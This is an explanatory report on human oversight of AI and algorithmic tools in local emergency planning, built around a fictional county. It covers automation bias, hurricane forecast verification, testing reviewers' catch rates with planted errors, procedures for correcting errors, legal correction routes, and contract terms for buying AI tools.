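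Sometimes nobody can show that the reviewer was wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that automation bias is hard to prove when the correct outcome is disputed, and that expert testimony appears to be the only workable proof for now. Its example is fairness in hiring, but a social vulnerability ranking has the same problem.

A planner could reasonably rely on the direction of these findings, but not the numbers. Making corrections easy and asking for an estimate first will probably help in Ashby too, but neither the 55% from Europe nor the 90% from Washington is a good predictor of what its engineer would do.

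### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 of these policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require.

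Green's second point is that the policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Suppose Ashby buys a flood model that nobody has tested on its river, and answers every criticism by saying an engineer approves each map. If a map later proves wrong, the supplier and the county can both blame the engineer, even though neither gave the engineer a way to find the error.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. In Ashby, the county would have to publish the model's test results and show that its engineer can find errors in the maps, then put the purchase to a public hearing and a vote.

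Later evidence partly supports Green. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that governments should stop relying on individual overseers and build a wider system around them that monitors results and reviews overrides. But it is too general to say that people cannot oversee algorithms, because the West Point cadets did better than the public, and experts on familiar tasks often showed little or no automation bias. A defender of oversight rules could reply that the rules should specify the training, time and evidence that reviewers need. Green's proposal would allow this, provided the agency shows that the arrangement works.

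A stronger objection is that institutions can fail in the same way as individuals. A board that sees only the supplier's brochure may approve a poor model even after a public hearing. FEMA, for example, adopted vulnerability data for its National Risk Index that its own expert group had rejected. The model and the river also keep changing after approval, so somebody still has to check the maps.

Public bodies need both kinds of oversight, but they should adopt Green's burden of proof. Until a county has some evidence that its reviewer catches errors, it shouldn't cite the reviewer as a reason to accept a model it would otherwise reject.

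### Hurricane forecasters check their results every season

The US National Hurricane Center has the kind of evidence that Green asks for. Its forecasters compare several models, and in 2025 they began using AI models in live forecasts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every six hours during a storm, they predict the position of its centre and its wind strength up to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did.

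The centre measures track error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain, it also calculates skill, which allows for the fact that some storms are easier to predict than others:

Skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. For Atlantic forecasts two days ahead in 2025, its error was 191.0 nautical miles. The official forecast had an error of 49.2 nautical miles, for a skill of 74%, and DeepMind's had an error of 41.4, for a skill of 78%.

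The table shows average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). Both forecasts in each pair cover the same storms and times.

| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
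| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had the smaller error in six of the eight comparisons. But its wind strength forecasts only roughly matched the official ones in the Atlantic and were worse in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, so a few difficult storms could have changed them.

These tables also let outsiders check the forecasters' claims about their own skill. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. The centre's figures for storm tracks in 2025 contradict this at most time ranges.

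DeepMind's lead has since grown. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on wind strength. In October, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana. But the official forecast was better on the storm's strength, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so there is little evidence from 2026 for the Atlantic.

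The experts do not improve every measure of a forecast. The best model alone now usually predicts a storm's track more accurately than forecasters do with its help, but the forecasters make the predictions more consistent. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's predicted track jumped around between updates, while the official forecast moved steadily east. The forecasters accept some loss of accuracy for this consistency because officials have to order evacuations based on each forecast. They also turn a predicted track into warnings that people can act on.

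Regular measurement shows which model to trust for each kind of forecast, including faults that an overall reputation for accuracy would hide. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well, but its forecasts of wind strength were worse than historical averages. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by two-thirds when they tested it on the 2025 storms.

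The US National Hurricane Center uses past errors to show the public how uncertain its forecasts are. On its maps, a cone shows where the centre of the storm will probably go. Staff set the cone's width so that two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years would fall within it. For 2026, they reduced the cone's radius for two-day Atlantic forecasts from 67 to 62 nautical miles because the forecasts had improved. The center's *Forecast Verification* page lists individual errors going back to 1970.

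### Why planners rarely get this feedback

In 2025 the hurricane centre could compare more than 2,300 predicted storm positions in the two oceans with the actual ones. Many of these tests were not independent because they came from the same storms. Ashby, however, may not get even one test of its 100-year map before the engineer retires.

When a flood does come, the plan may have changed the result. If the Millfield pumping station works, the streets stay dry, and the county can't observe how deep the water would have been without it, which is what the model predicted. The county also can't observe how much damage the same money would have prevented in Riverside. Hurricane forecasters avoid this problem because their forecasts don't alter the hurricane's path. They also repeat the same task every six hours, while a planner may choose one pumping station in a career.

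Ashby can still collect feedback on predictions it can check sooner. After an ordinary flood, staff could compare measured depths with the model's, and after a drill they could compare evacuation times with the plan's assumptions. These results provide little evidence about the 100-year flood, but they may show that a reviewer routinely approves implausible figures. Statements in a drafted plan are even easier to check, because the sources already exist and someone can compare each statement with them today.

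### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an AI assistant drafts a chapter with 200 factual statements, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors will find 6 on average and miss 4. Correcting those 6 reduces the share of wrong statements from 5% to 2%, but the chance that the reviewer finds all 10 is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

A second, independent reviewer with the same catch rate finds 60% of the remaining 4 errors. If the second reviewer has seen the first reviewer's approval and therefore reads less carefully, the rate might drop to 20% (an invented figure).

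| Review | Errors found | Errors left | Share of the 200 statements still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| One reviewer | 6 | 4 | 2% |
| Second reviewer, independent | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Second reviewer, has seen the approval | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.6% |

Hiding the first reviewer's approval from the second does not guarantee that they miss errors independently. Suppose 5 of the 10 errors are easy and everyone finds them, while each reviewer has only a 20% chance of finding any given one of the 5 hard errors. Each reviewer still catches 6 out of 10 on average. The 4 errors that the first reviewer leaves are all hard, so the second finds only 0.8 of them on average, and 3.2 remain. The same number remained when the second reviewer deferred to the first.

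Ashby would therefore gain more from having the second reviewer look for errors in a different way. If the engineer compares the draft with the cited documents, the second reviewer could search the paper archive for floods that the draft leaves out.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Offices with the same override rate can have very different results. In a hypothetical example, four offices each review 200 statements and override 6, a rate of 3%.

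| Office | Wrong statements in the draft | Wrong statements among the 6 overrides | Original errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Office A has a good tool and an excellent reviewer, while Office C has a bad tool and a reviewer who misses most of its errors. In Office D, the reviewer rejected six correct statements and may have replaced them with wrong ones. All four offices have the same override rate because the rate doesn't account for how many errors the draft contained or how many correct statements the reviewer rejected.

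Setting a target for more overrides would not help. The European professionals often rejected their AI's preference, and they did no better than they did without it. Rejecting a correct output can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988 and shot it down.

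### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, a county needs a draft with some known errors. Someone other than the reviewer can copy a draft chapter, change 20 correct statements into wrong ones and keep a list of the changes. If the reviewer finds 12 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%.

Twenty planted errors is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 39% to 78% using Wilson's method for proportions. If the chapter had 10 real errors, a reviewer in that range would miss about 2 to 6 of them. To reduce the margin to about 10 percentage points either way, the county would need more than 90 planted errors. It could spread them over several documents and reviewers if it wanted only an average for the office.

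The test also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer finds 6 real errors along with the 12 planted ones, a catch rate of 60% implies that the draft contained about 10 real errors (6 ÷ 0.6), so about 4 are left. The ends of the interval give a range of 2 to 9. These estimates are valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

That assumption fails if the planted errors are too obvious. Any reviewer would notice a shelter with room for 50,000 people in a county of 60,000, so an office that planted such errors would overestimate how many real ones its reviewers catch. Mistakes copied from earlier drafts work better, such as an error rate measured in Riverside but applied to Millfield, or a budget approval reported as completed work. A few of the 20 should be omissions, such as a known flood deleted from the list. Planting too many errors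 in one chapter may make the reviewer unusually suspicious. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, though not when, and that it won't use the results to punish them.

Every planted error must be removed before anyone uses the chapter. The reviewer in this example missed 8 of them, and another careful reader could easily miss them too. A false shelter address left in the plan could send families to the wrong building. The safest method is to keep the planted errors out of the original draft, transfer only the reviewer's valid corrections to it, and check all 20 places against the list. The test copy needs a clear label and a folder that the AI assistant cannot search, or the assistant may cite a planted error as fact in the next plan.

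## How errors are reported, corrected and passed on

If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in a draft, the other 40% end up in the published plan, where residents may be the first to notice them. The county then has to correct each error and everything that relied on it. A correction procedure sets out who does this and by when.

### Ten steps, each with an owner

The procedure below would suit a county of Ashby's size. The suggested time limits apply to the most serious errors, those that could injure someone before the county finishes fixing them.

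| Step | Owner | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone; the planner runs the inbox | Someone notices the error | Same day, for staff |
| Acknowledge | Planner | The report arrives | 1 working day |
| Rank by possible harm | Director | The planner acknowledges the report | Same day |
| Suspend or warn | Director | The director ranks the error | Same day |
| Find the cause | County engineer | The director ranks the error | 10 working days |
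| Repair | Whoever maintains the faulty part | The engineer names the cause | Date agreed in writing |
| Retest | Someone who did not make the repair | The repair arrives | 5 working days |
| Notify users | Planner | The repair passes its test | 1 working day |
| Reopen decisions | Whoever made each decision | The notice arrives | Next meeting, or before spending more money |
| Close with a public note | Director | The county has dealt with the last affected document | 5 working days |

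The director should rank error reports by the harm that could result if they are right, without waiting for confirmation. An unconfirmed report that a care home would flood therefore comes before a proven mistake in a budget table. For the same reason, the warning goes out before the engineer has found the cause. Suspending a tool can also do harm, because withdrawing a flood map may leave crews with an older and worse one. Printing a warning on the map is often better.

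The event that starts a deadline matters as much as its length. The Department of Education's *Information Quality Guidelines* allow 120 days to answer a correction request, counted from the day a branch chief receives it, so a month in another inbox doesn't count toward the limit. According to FEMA's *What Happens after a LOMC Application is Submitted?*, a guide to flood map changes, a review can take up to 90 days once the agency has all the information it asked for. Ashby should count from the day a report reaches any member of staff, and refer any step that misses its limit to the county manager.

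Staff also need a way to report errors. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave federal agencies until March 2026 to set one up for language model outputs that breach two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A false statement that crews had cleared a culvert would breach the first. Suppliers must also accept user feedback, although a general inbox is enough. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency may have grounds to end the contract. These rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

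### Four faults that need different repairs

The same symptom, such as a wrong depth in the plan, can come from four different faults.

| Fault | Example in Ashby | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The terrain file gives a street the wrong height | Correct the file and rerun the model |
| Wrong model | The model cannot represent a blocked culvert | Change the model or rule out that use, then recheck its other results |
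| Wrong use of a sound output | Someone turns planning depths into evacuation thresholds | Withdraw the thresholds and retrain staff; leave the model alone |
| Plan now out of date | A developer builds 50 homes after the board adopts the plan | Update the plan, and make large building permits trigger a review |

The engineer can find the source of a problem by working backwards from the plan. If the plan misquotes the model's output, or applies it to a purpose it doesn't suit, the fault is in how the model was used. If not, the engineer checks the inputs against what was true when the county ran the model. If an input was wrong, the engineer corrects it and reruns the model, and if the result is still wrong, the model has a fault as well. If everything was right on the day the board voted, the plan has become outdated through no one's error.

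Misdiagnosing a failure wastes money and can leave the danger in place. For example, replacing the flood model would not stop staff from using flood maps for the wrong purpose. The EDPS recommends a set procedure for root-cause analysis, which traces a failure to its underlying cause. In its checklist, the EDPS describes this as a review of the whole system and warns against scapegoating. The warning is practical, because the person who made a mistake usually knows the most about it and will say less if they could lose their job as a result of the review.

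### A care home outside the flood zone

Larch House is a fictional care home in Riverside with 48 residents, 20 of whom use wheelchairs. Its manager sees that the county's online map marks the home as outside the flood zone, although water reached the kitchen door in 2011. The manager emails the planner.

The director gives the report the highest severity rating that afternoon, adds a warning to the map and asks a neighbouring county to lend vehicles if the river rises. The engineer then finds that the flood model correctly shows 0.9 m of water where the building stands. But the county's building records place Larch House at its entrance gate, 300 m away and uphill, so the software used the depth at the gate, which was zero.

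The error is in the data, and correcting this one record would fix only the visible problem. The engineer asks why the record pointed to the gate and learns that the address office marks every property at its road entrance so that ambulance drivers can find it. This causes no problem in flood mapping for a house five metres from the road, but on large sites the location can be badly wrong. A search for buildings more than 50 m from their entrance finds 26 other sites, including a primary school that is also in the flood zone.

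Correcting the record changes several other documents. (The table follows Larch House alone.)

| Item | What it relied on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure count | Building records and flood map | 1,000 residents | 1,048 residents |
| Damage estimate | Building records and flood map | $18 million | $20 million |
| Shelter places needed | Exposure count | 250 | 310 |
| Shelter places available | Flood map and building records | 280 | 250 |
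| Wheelchair transport | Exposure count and evacuation register | 16 people, 2 runs | 36 people, 5 runs |
| Grant application | Damage estimate | $18 million | Amended figure sent |
| Published plan | All of the above | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |

The plan assumed that a quarter of the exposed residents would need a public shelter. Everyone at Larch House would need one, along with 12 staff, which adds 60 places to the demand. The county had also listed the home's own hall as a reserve shelter because it considered the hall dry, so the supply falls by 30 places. Together, these changes turn a spare capacity of 30 places into a shortage of 60.

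Transport is also inadequate. The county has two accessible vehicles that carry four wheelchairs each, and a round trip takes 45 minutes. The five trips needed would take 3 hours 45 minutes, but the county expects only three hours' warning of a flood. A third vehicle would reduce the number of trips to three, which would take 2 hours 15 minutes.

Searching the county's files for "Larch House" would find the building record and the list of shelters, but not the transport schedule or the grant application, which contain only totals. The county can find those with a dependency record, which lists every document that used a given figure. It can build this record by reading its output records in reverse. If the output record for the shelter chapter lists the exposure count as a source, the dependency record for the exposure count lists the shelter chapter.

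The links also lead to the board's vote on the pumping station, because exposure scores feed the ranking. Reopening a decision means reviewing it, and the decision may stand. The exposure score counts buildings, so one more building leaves Riverside's score at 0.9. If the county counted people instead, the score might rise to 0.92 and Riverside's total to 0.66, which is still between Millfield's totals of 0.64 with a clear culvert and 0.69 with a half-blocked one. The board keeps its decision and records the reason.

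For the retest, the planner reruns the whole chain and checks Larch House, the other 26 sites and 20 ordinary houses whose results should not have changed. The planner also removes version 2.0 from the folder the AI assistant searches, because otherwise the next draft may list the care home's hall as a shelter again.

Dependency records have gaps. They miss a number that someone retyped into an email, and they don't show who downloaded the plan. The public note is partly for those readers:

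> Our emergency plan wrongly showed Larch House outside the flood zone, because our records placed it at its entrance gate. Water at Larch House could be about 0.9 metres deep. We have opened a new reserve shelter with 60 places and arranged a third accessible vehicle. We found and corrected the same mistake for a primary school. The flood depths on our map have not changed. If you have version 2.0 of the plan, please replace it with version 2.1.

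The note leaves out how many residents use wheelchairs, because readers don't need that to correct their copies.

### Finding errors through exercises

The manager of Larch House found the error by chance. Planners can use an exercise to look for such errors, provided they bring in evidence from outside the plan. Ashby could phone every care home on the health department's list and ask each one what the plan has arranged for it. Staff could also drive the evacuation route in the real vehicle and count the beds in the shelter.

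After an exercise or a real flood, an after-action review compares what happened with the plan and examines why they differed. Suppose a drill at Larch House shows that a run takes 70 minutes instead of 45. Three runs now take 3 hours 30 minutes, again longer than the warning. A fourth vehicle would not help, because two runs would carry only 32 of the 36 people and the other four would still need a third. The county needs five vehicles, a nearer shelter or an earlier start.

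The next step in the review is to find the cause. The 45 minutes came from route-planning software, which had estimated the driving time correctly. The planner had used that figure as the time for the whole run and allowed no time for loading wheelchairs one at a time on a lift. Because the planner misused a correct estimate, the software doesn't need replacing, but every other transport estimate from it needs checking.

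Even 70 minutes may be too low, since the drill took place in daylight on dry roads with staff who knew it was coming. A real flood gives better evidence, but a small one can give people false confidence. If the water stopped short of Larch House, its staff would not find out whether the evacuation would have worked.

A review corrects errors only if someone acts on it. FEMA's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program pairs each after-action report with an improvement plan that lists who will make each fix and by when. The EDPS also wants staff training to include known failures as practice scenarios. Ashby's next exercise could include a school whose marker is in the wrong place, to see whether anyone notices.

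### Legal routes to a correction

The manager of Larch House relied on the county's goodwill. Several laws and policies give people a more formal way to ask for a correction, but each covers a particular kind of error.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can correct | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Information Quality Act request | People and organisations that use the information or that it affects | Information a federal agency has published | 120 days, unless the requester agrees to more |
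| Rectification in the EU and UK | The person the data describe | That person's data | One month, or up to three for complex requests |
| Review and appeal under M-25-21 | Individuals affected by a decision made with high-impact federal AI | The decision | "Timely"; no number of days |
| FEMA map amendment | Property owners | A property wrongly placed inside the flood zone | Up to 90 days |
| FEMA map revision | Communities with new data | The flood map | Up to 90 days for review |
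| Appeal against a proposed FEMA flood level | Owners and tenants | The proposed level, before it is final | Must file within 90 days |

**Information Quality Act.** This 2000 law lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019) set a 120-day limit for responding, after agencies had often taken a year or more. The agency must answer each technical argument, and the people who decide an appeal must not have worked on the first answer. The rules cover machine learning, as well as outside models that an agency relies on for a risk assessment. They don't cover information that stays inside government, so nobody can use them to challenge an unpublished planning model.

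FEMA's *Information Quality Standards* page invites petitions about influential scientific or statistical information, and FEMA handles these petitions through the DHS process. A county that disputed its National Risk Index score could try filing one. It might also need to send a request to the Census Bureau, which supplies the vulnerability data, because OMB makes each agency responsible for the data it contributes to a shared product. The Census Bureau's *Correction Procedures* give people 30 days to appeal a refusal.

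Agencies can miss the deadlines in this process. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2020), a US group that campaigns against regulation, reported that NASA had left one of its requests unanswered for 188 days and the Environmental Protection Agency another for 245. Two requests from one group don't show how common such delays are.

A requester has little recourse when that happens. In *Advocates v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that it could not review an alleged breach of the Act. The ruling also describes the 2011 DHS guidelines, which put the burden of proof on the requester and let the department choose how much to correct. In *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit by people who believed explosives had brought down a building near the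 World Trade Center. The court did not need to examine that theory, because the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties". A county with sound evidence about its flood risk would face the same obstacle.

The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, would require OMB and the agencies to update their guidelines and keep correction processes accessible (congress.wiki, 2025). It last advanced in February 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

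**Rectification in Europe.** Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed. The UK has kept this right. A resident could use it to correct an address or a medical need on an evacuation register, and could challenge a refusal through the regulator or a court. Article 19 also requires the organisation to report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is the only one of these routes with a clear duty to pass a correction on. However, the right would rarely apply to the model behind a plan, because a flood depth usually describes land rather than a person.

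Vought's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies using high-impact AI to offer affected individuals a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies may adapt an existing appeals process. They must also, where appropriate, let the public comment on how they use the AI, and take the comments into account. A whole neighbourhood can comment, but a reply isn't guaranteed, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

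FEMA's flood maps help determine who must buy flood insurance, and they have the most developed correction process. According to the State of Tennessee's *Letters of Map Changes*, an owner can request an amendment if FEMA wrongly included a property in the flood zone, and a community can request a revision based on new data or physical changes. FEMA accepts online requests from any applicant, and licensed surveyors and engineers can get an instant decision on simple amendments.

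When FEMA proposes new flood levels, an owner or tenant who believes the change harms their property rights can appeal, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The only permitted ground is evidence that the levels are scientifically or technically incorrect, according to a copy of the same rules on Lexaris, a legal database.

### Why communities can rarely challenge a planning model

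None of these routes would have helped Larch House. The federal routes don't apply because the county made the error, and the European ones don't apply in Ashby. Even if FEMA had made the same mistake on its own map, the owner could not have used the amendment process, which is for removing a property from the flood zone. That process suits owners who want to stop paying for insurance. People wrongly shown as safe on a map have less reason to check it and would need the community to request a revision.

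Most of the other routes protect individuals who can point to a decision or record about them, which people harmed by a planning model can rarely do. The Information Quality Act covers published models, but whoever requests a correction has to prove the error, which is hard without the model's data. OMB tells agencies to publish influential analyses in enough detail for others to reproduce them, including the algorithms and assumptions, but it allows exceptions for trade secrets. The FEMA map process comes closest to what a community needs because local evidence can change the science behind a map, but it applies to only one hazard and one set of maps.

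There is a case for limiting the kinds of request that are accepted. Staff had to answer the request about the World Trade Center and then an appeal, and a small county could spend all its time on complaints of that kind. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025), OMB's report on twenty years of requests, stresses that the process is for challenging technical information, not for debating policy. Ashby could adopt the same limit. It could let any resident or organisation challenge a factual claim in the plan, provided they say what is wrong and how they know. It could also promise a written answer within 30 days and send appeals to someone who had no part in the first answer.

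### The National Risk Index backlog

In 2023, FEMA asked for feedback on the National Risk Index, and more than 100 commenters responded. According to GAO, staff recorded over 600 individual responses and combined them into 152 action items. By April 2025, they had marked 14 complete, about 9%. The other 138 were in progress, not started or waiting for future updates to the index.

FEMA published its request in May 2023, so it completed those 14 items in a little under two years. At that rate, the rest would take about 19 more years. This projection is crude because one large update could complete dozens of items at once, and FEMA updated the data in December 2025. But no further update is planned, so any item that still needs one has no completion date.

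Some of the 152 items may be suggestions rather than errors, and leaving those open could be reasonable. FEMA sorted the items by the part of the index they concerned and the time and effort they would take, which makes it hard to tell suggestions from errors. GAO's account doesn't mention any sorting by possible harm. Sorting by effort tends to favour quick fixes, such as clearer wording on a web page, over fixing a flaw that gives a county the wrong rank.

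FEMA officials thought the webinars, the 2023 comment period and occasional contact with users were sufficient. They also pointed to a help page and an email inbox. State hazard mitigation officers, who are among the index's main intended users, told GAO they knew of no way to give feedback on its usefulness. GAO recommended a systematic process for collecting and using comments. DHS agreed and promised to consult user groups "as appropriate" by 31 December 2027.

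That promise covers how FEMA will gather new comments, but it sets no date for finishing the 138 items that were still open in April 2025. Some of those items will be more than four years old by the deadline. FEMA could start by publishing the list, with an owner, a possible harm and a date for each item, so that a county could at least see whether anyone has dealt with the problem it reported.

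## Buying AI tools and running them in small agencies

FEMA could correct the National Risk Index itself because it controls the formula. Ashby County licenses its flood model, so when the county engineer pointed out that the model cannot represent a blocked culvert, only the supplier could change it. Buyers like the county also rely on the supplier to tell them what data the model was trained on and when a new version arrives. The county can learn other things only by testing the model from outside or using rights it secured in the contract.

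### What is on the market

The most detailed picture of the products on sale comes from *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND report by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues published in August 2026. They divided the field into 45 task areas: 20 in response, 16 in recovery and nine in preparedness. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they searched the web, company databases and conference exhibitor lists, partly with language models, and asked experts for suggestions. They narrowed 1,892 candidates to 1,179 products from 717 companies. They also used language models to collect details of each product from public sources, and software and people checked the results.

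Of the products studied, 12% support preparedness, compared with 53% for response and 36% for recovery. Two-thirds of the preparedness products are general tools, such as document processors and meeting assistants, with no sign that they were designed for emergency management or used in it. The preparedness products that score hazards usually leave planners to work out what to build or fund. The 12% figure may leave out some planning tools, because the study excluded mitigation and its search favoured companies with a strong online presence.

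Jensen and colleagues found several barriers between buying a product and using it:

- **Installation.** 62% of products need technical work to connect them to existing systems, and only 15% work straight away.
- **Data.** 44% need a continuing supply of data from the user, and another 48% need files or instructions at each use.
- **Dependence.** About one in five is an add-on that works only with another product, which the marketing does not always make clear.
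- **Connection.** 78% stop working without the internet. A planner can usually wait for the connection to return, but staff who need to open the plan during a flood can't.
- **Price.** Most companies publish no prices. The researchers searched procurement databases and even council agendas, but still could not produce cost figures they trusted.

Suppliers offer much more evidence that people use their products than that the products work. About three-quarters of the products have documented use at several sites or in several countries, but Jensen and colleagues, who did not test the products, warn that this is not evidence of performance. Suppliers of fewer than 1% claimed to follow either of two leading standards for managing AI. Auditors can certify a company against one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, but nobody can independently verify a claim to follow the other, from the US standards agency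 NIST. A certificate would describe how the company manages its AI, not how accurately it predicts flood depths in Millfield. Ashby should therefore ask for measured errors on rivers like its own and the names of customers it can call.

### Who runs the tools

Most local agencies have very few people to do this work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) surveyed US agencies between August 2024 and March 2025. Of the 1,689 local agencies that responded, 57% had at most one permanent full-time post, including 22% that had no permanent post at all. Most directors of these agencies without a permanent post are unpaid, and 62% have other professional duties.

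The true share of very small agencies is probably higher, because agencies serving under 50,000 people responded about half as often as those serving more than 500,000. Fewer than a quarter of the 7,164 agencies contacted took part. Of the responding agencies that served under 50,000 people, 73% had at most one permanent post. Ashby is comparatively well staffed, with 60,000 residents and a director, a planner and an engineer to call on. Its fictional neighbour Tarn County has 9,000 residents and one emergency manager.

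Local agencies spend an average of 11% of their staff time on mitigation, or about 200 hours a year for one person working 1,800 hours. Tracing every claim in a 120-page plan would take 60 of those hours, not counting the time needed to install software or read a contract. One local official told Argonne National Laboratory, "I don't have the time to explore the state of the market." Larger teams can be stretched too. The director of a six-person team in Saluda County, South Carolina, told ProPublica that they handle everything from the county's IT to a spay and neuter programme.

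### Testing a model from outside

When a federal agency cannot inspect a high-impact system, Vought requires it to test the system from outside, for example with queries or test data, but leaves the agency to design the tests.

Querying is a suitable way to test a drafting assistant. Tarn's manager could ask 50 questions about public documents and compare the answers with the pages they come from. If all 50 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a plan with 1,200 similar claims would contain about 70 errors. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, the manager would need to ask about 300 questions and find no errors in the answers. At three minutes per question, that would take 15 hours, and the manager would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the model.

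If only the supplier can run a flood model, it makes sense for the county to give the supplier the test data. Vought recommends checking whether the supplier has adjusted the model to fit the test, which the county can do by withholding some of the measurements. Suppose the 1987 file records flood depths at 12 places in Millfield. Ashby gives the supplier the rainfall, the 1987 terrain and all 12 locations, but the measured depths for only six. If the average error is 0.1 m at those six and 0.5 m at the others, the supplier has probably tuned the model to the depths it was given, and 0.5 m is the better guide to the model's accuracy.

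A supplier could also run the test on a better version than the one it sells, so the county should repeat a few of the cases in its own account after buying.

### Contract terms that make checking possible

A supplier may refuse to help with any of this unless the contract requires it. Vought advises federal agencies to keep the rights to their data and to any improvements to it, such as cleaning and labelling. He also suggests terms that provide for performance monitoring and prevent lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too difficult or expensive. But his advice on procurement does not mention notice of model changes, logs or deadlines for corrections.

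The terms below would fill those gaps. They are suggestions for a body like Ashby, not model clauses from any government.

| Term | What to ask for | What it lets the county do |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | A trial account on the version for sale, and the right to publish results | Check the supplier's accuracy figures |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice, with the old version available throughout | Compare versions before the map changes |
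| Data use | No training on county data without written permission; deletion on request | Enforce its data boundaries |
| Logs | The model version, time and user for every output | Complete its output records |
| Corrections | A reply in one working day, and a repair or a date for one in ten | Meet its own deadlines |
| Export | All results, settings and records in an open format, at no extra charge | Keep the evidence for as long as the plan relies on it |
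| Exit | Six months' warning if the product, or one it depends on, is ending, and a final export | Change supplier without losing its records |

Agencies can easily neglect plans for exporting their results and ending a subscription, because these matter only later. A five-year mitigation plan may rely on software with a one-year subscription. If Ashby cancelled without exporting its results, it would still have a picture of the flood map but not the water depth at each building. If someone later found an error in the terrain data, the county would be unable to work out which homes it affected.

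Tarn has little power to negotiate. Jensen and colleagues report that local governments sometimes get AI through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or contracts that another body negotiated. If Tarn used a card or a free account, it would normally have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Its best chance of getting better terms is to join a state contract. By 2025, about 41% of states had adopted procurement terms specific to AI.

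Without such a contract, the manager can limit use of the tool to account for each missing term. If the supplier may train on customers' files, the manager should upload only public documents. If the supplier gives no notice of model changes, the manager should save every result the plan relies on and recheck it before using the tool to update the plan.

### A minimum arrangement for one person

The arrangement below is an untested proposal based on the staffing figures, the gaps in suppliers' evidence and the experiments on human reviewers. It gives Tarn's manager about one working week a year for checking AI, a figure that relies on rough estimates of how long each task takes.

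| What the manager does | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Writes a one-page system record for the main tool | 4 |
| Checks the tool against local evidence, such as past floods and five familiar places | 6 |
| Traces claims in AI-drafted text to their sources | 20 |
| Swaps reviews with a neighbouring county | 8 |
| Reads notices of changes and corrections | 2 |

The swap is necessary because Tarn has nobody else to check the manager's analysis. The 20 hours for tracing claims also limit how much AI text the county can use. At three minutes a claim, 20 hours is enough for 400 claims, or about 40 pages. An AI assistant could draft 400 pages in an afternoon, but the manager would not have time to check most of them.

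A state or national body would do the work that is the same for every county. It would test flood models on rivers of different kinds and floods of different sizes, and rerun a fixed set of questions on each new version of a drafting assistant. It would also negotiate the contract, state which types of data each approved tool may receive, and pass corrections on to every county that uses the tool.

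Tarn should not use AI to set evacuation thresholds, and it should not choose a site or household for help based on an AI score alone. It should keep the evacuation register out of AI tools altogether, because the manager has no time to run a separate secure workspace. It should not let an AI agent send or publish anything without approval, and it should not adopt text that nobody has time to check.

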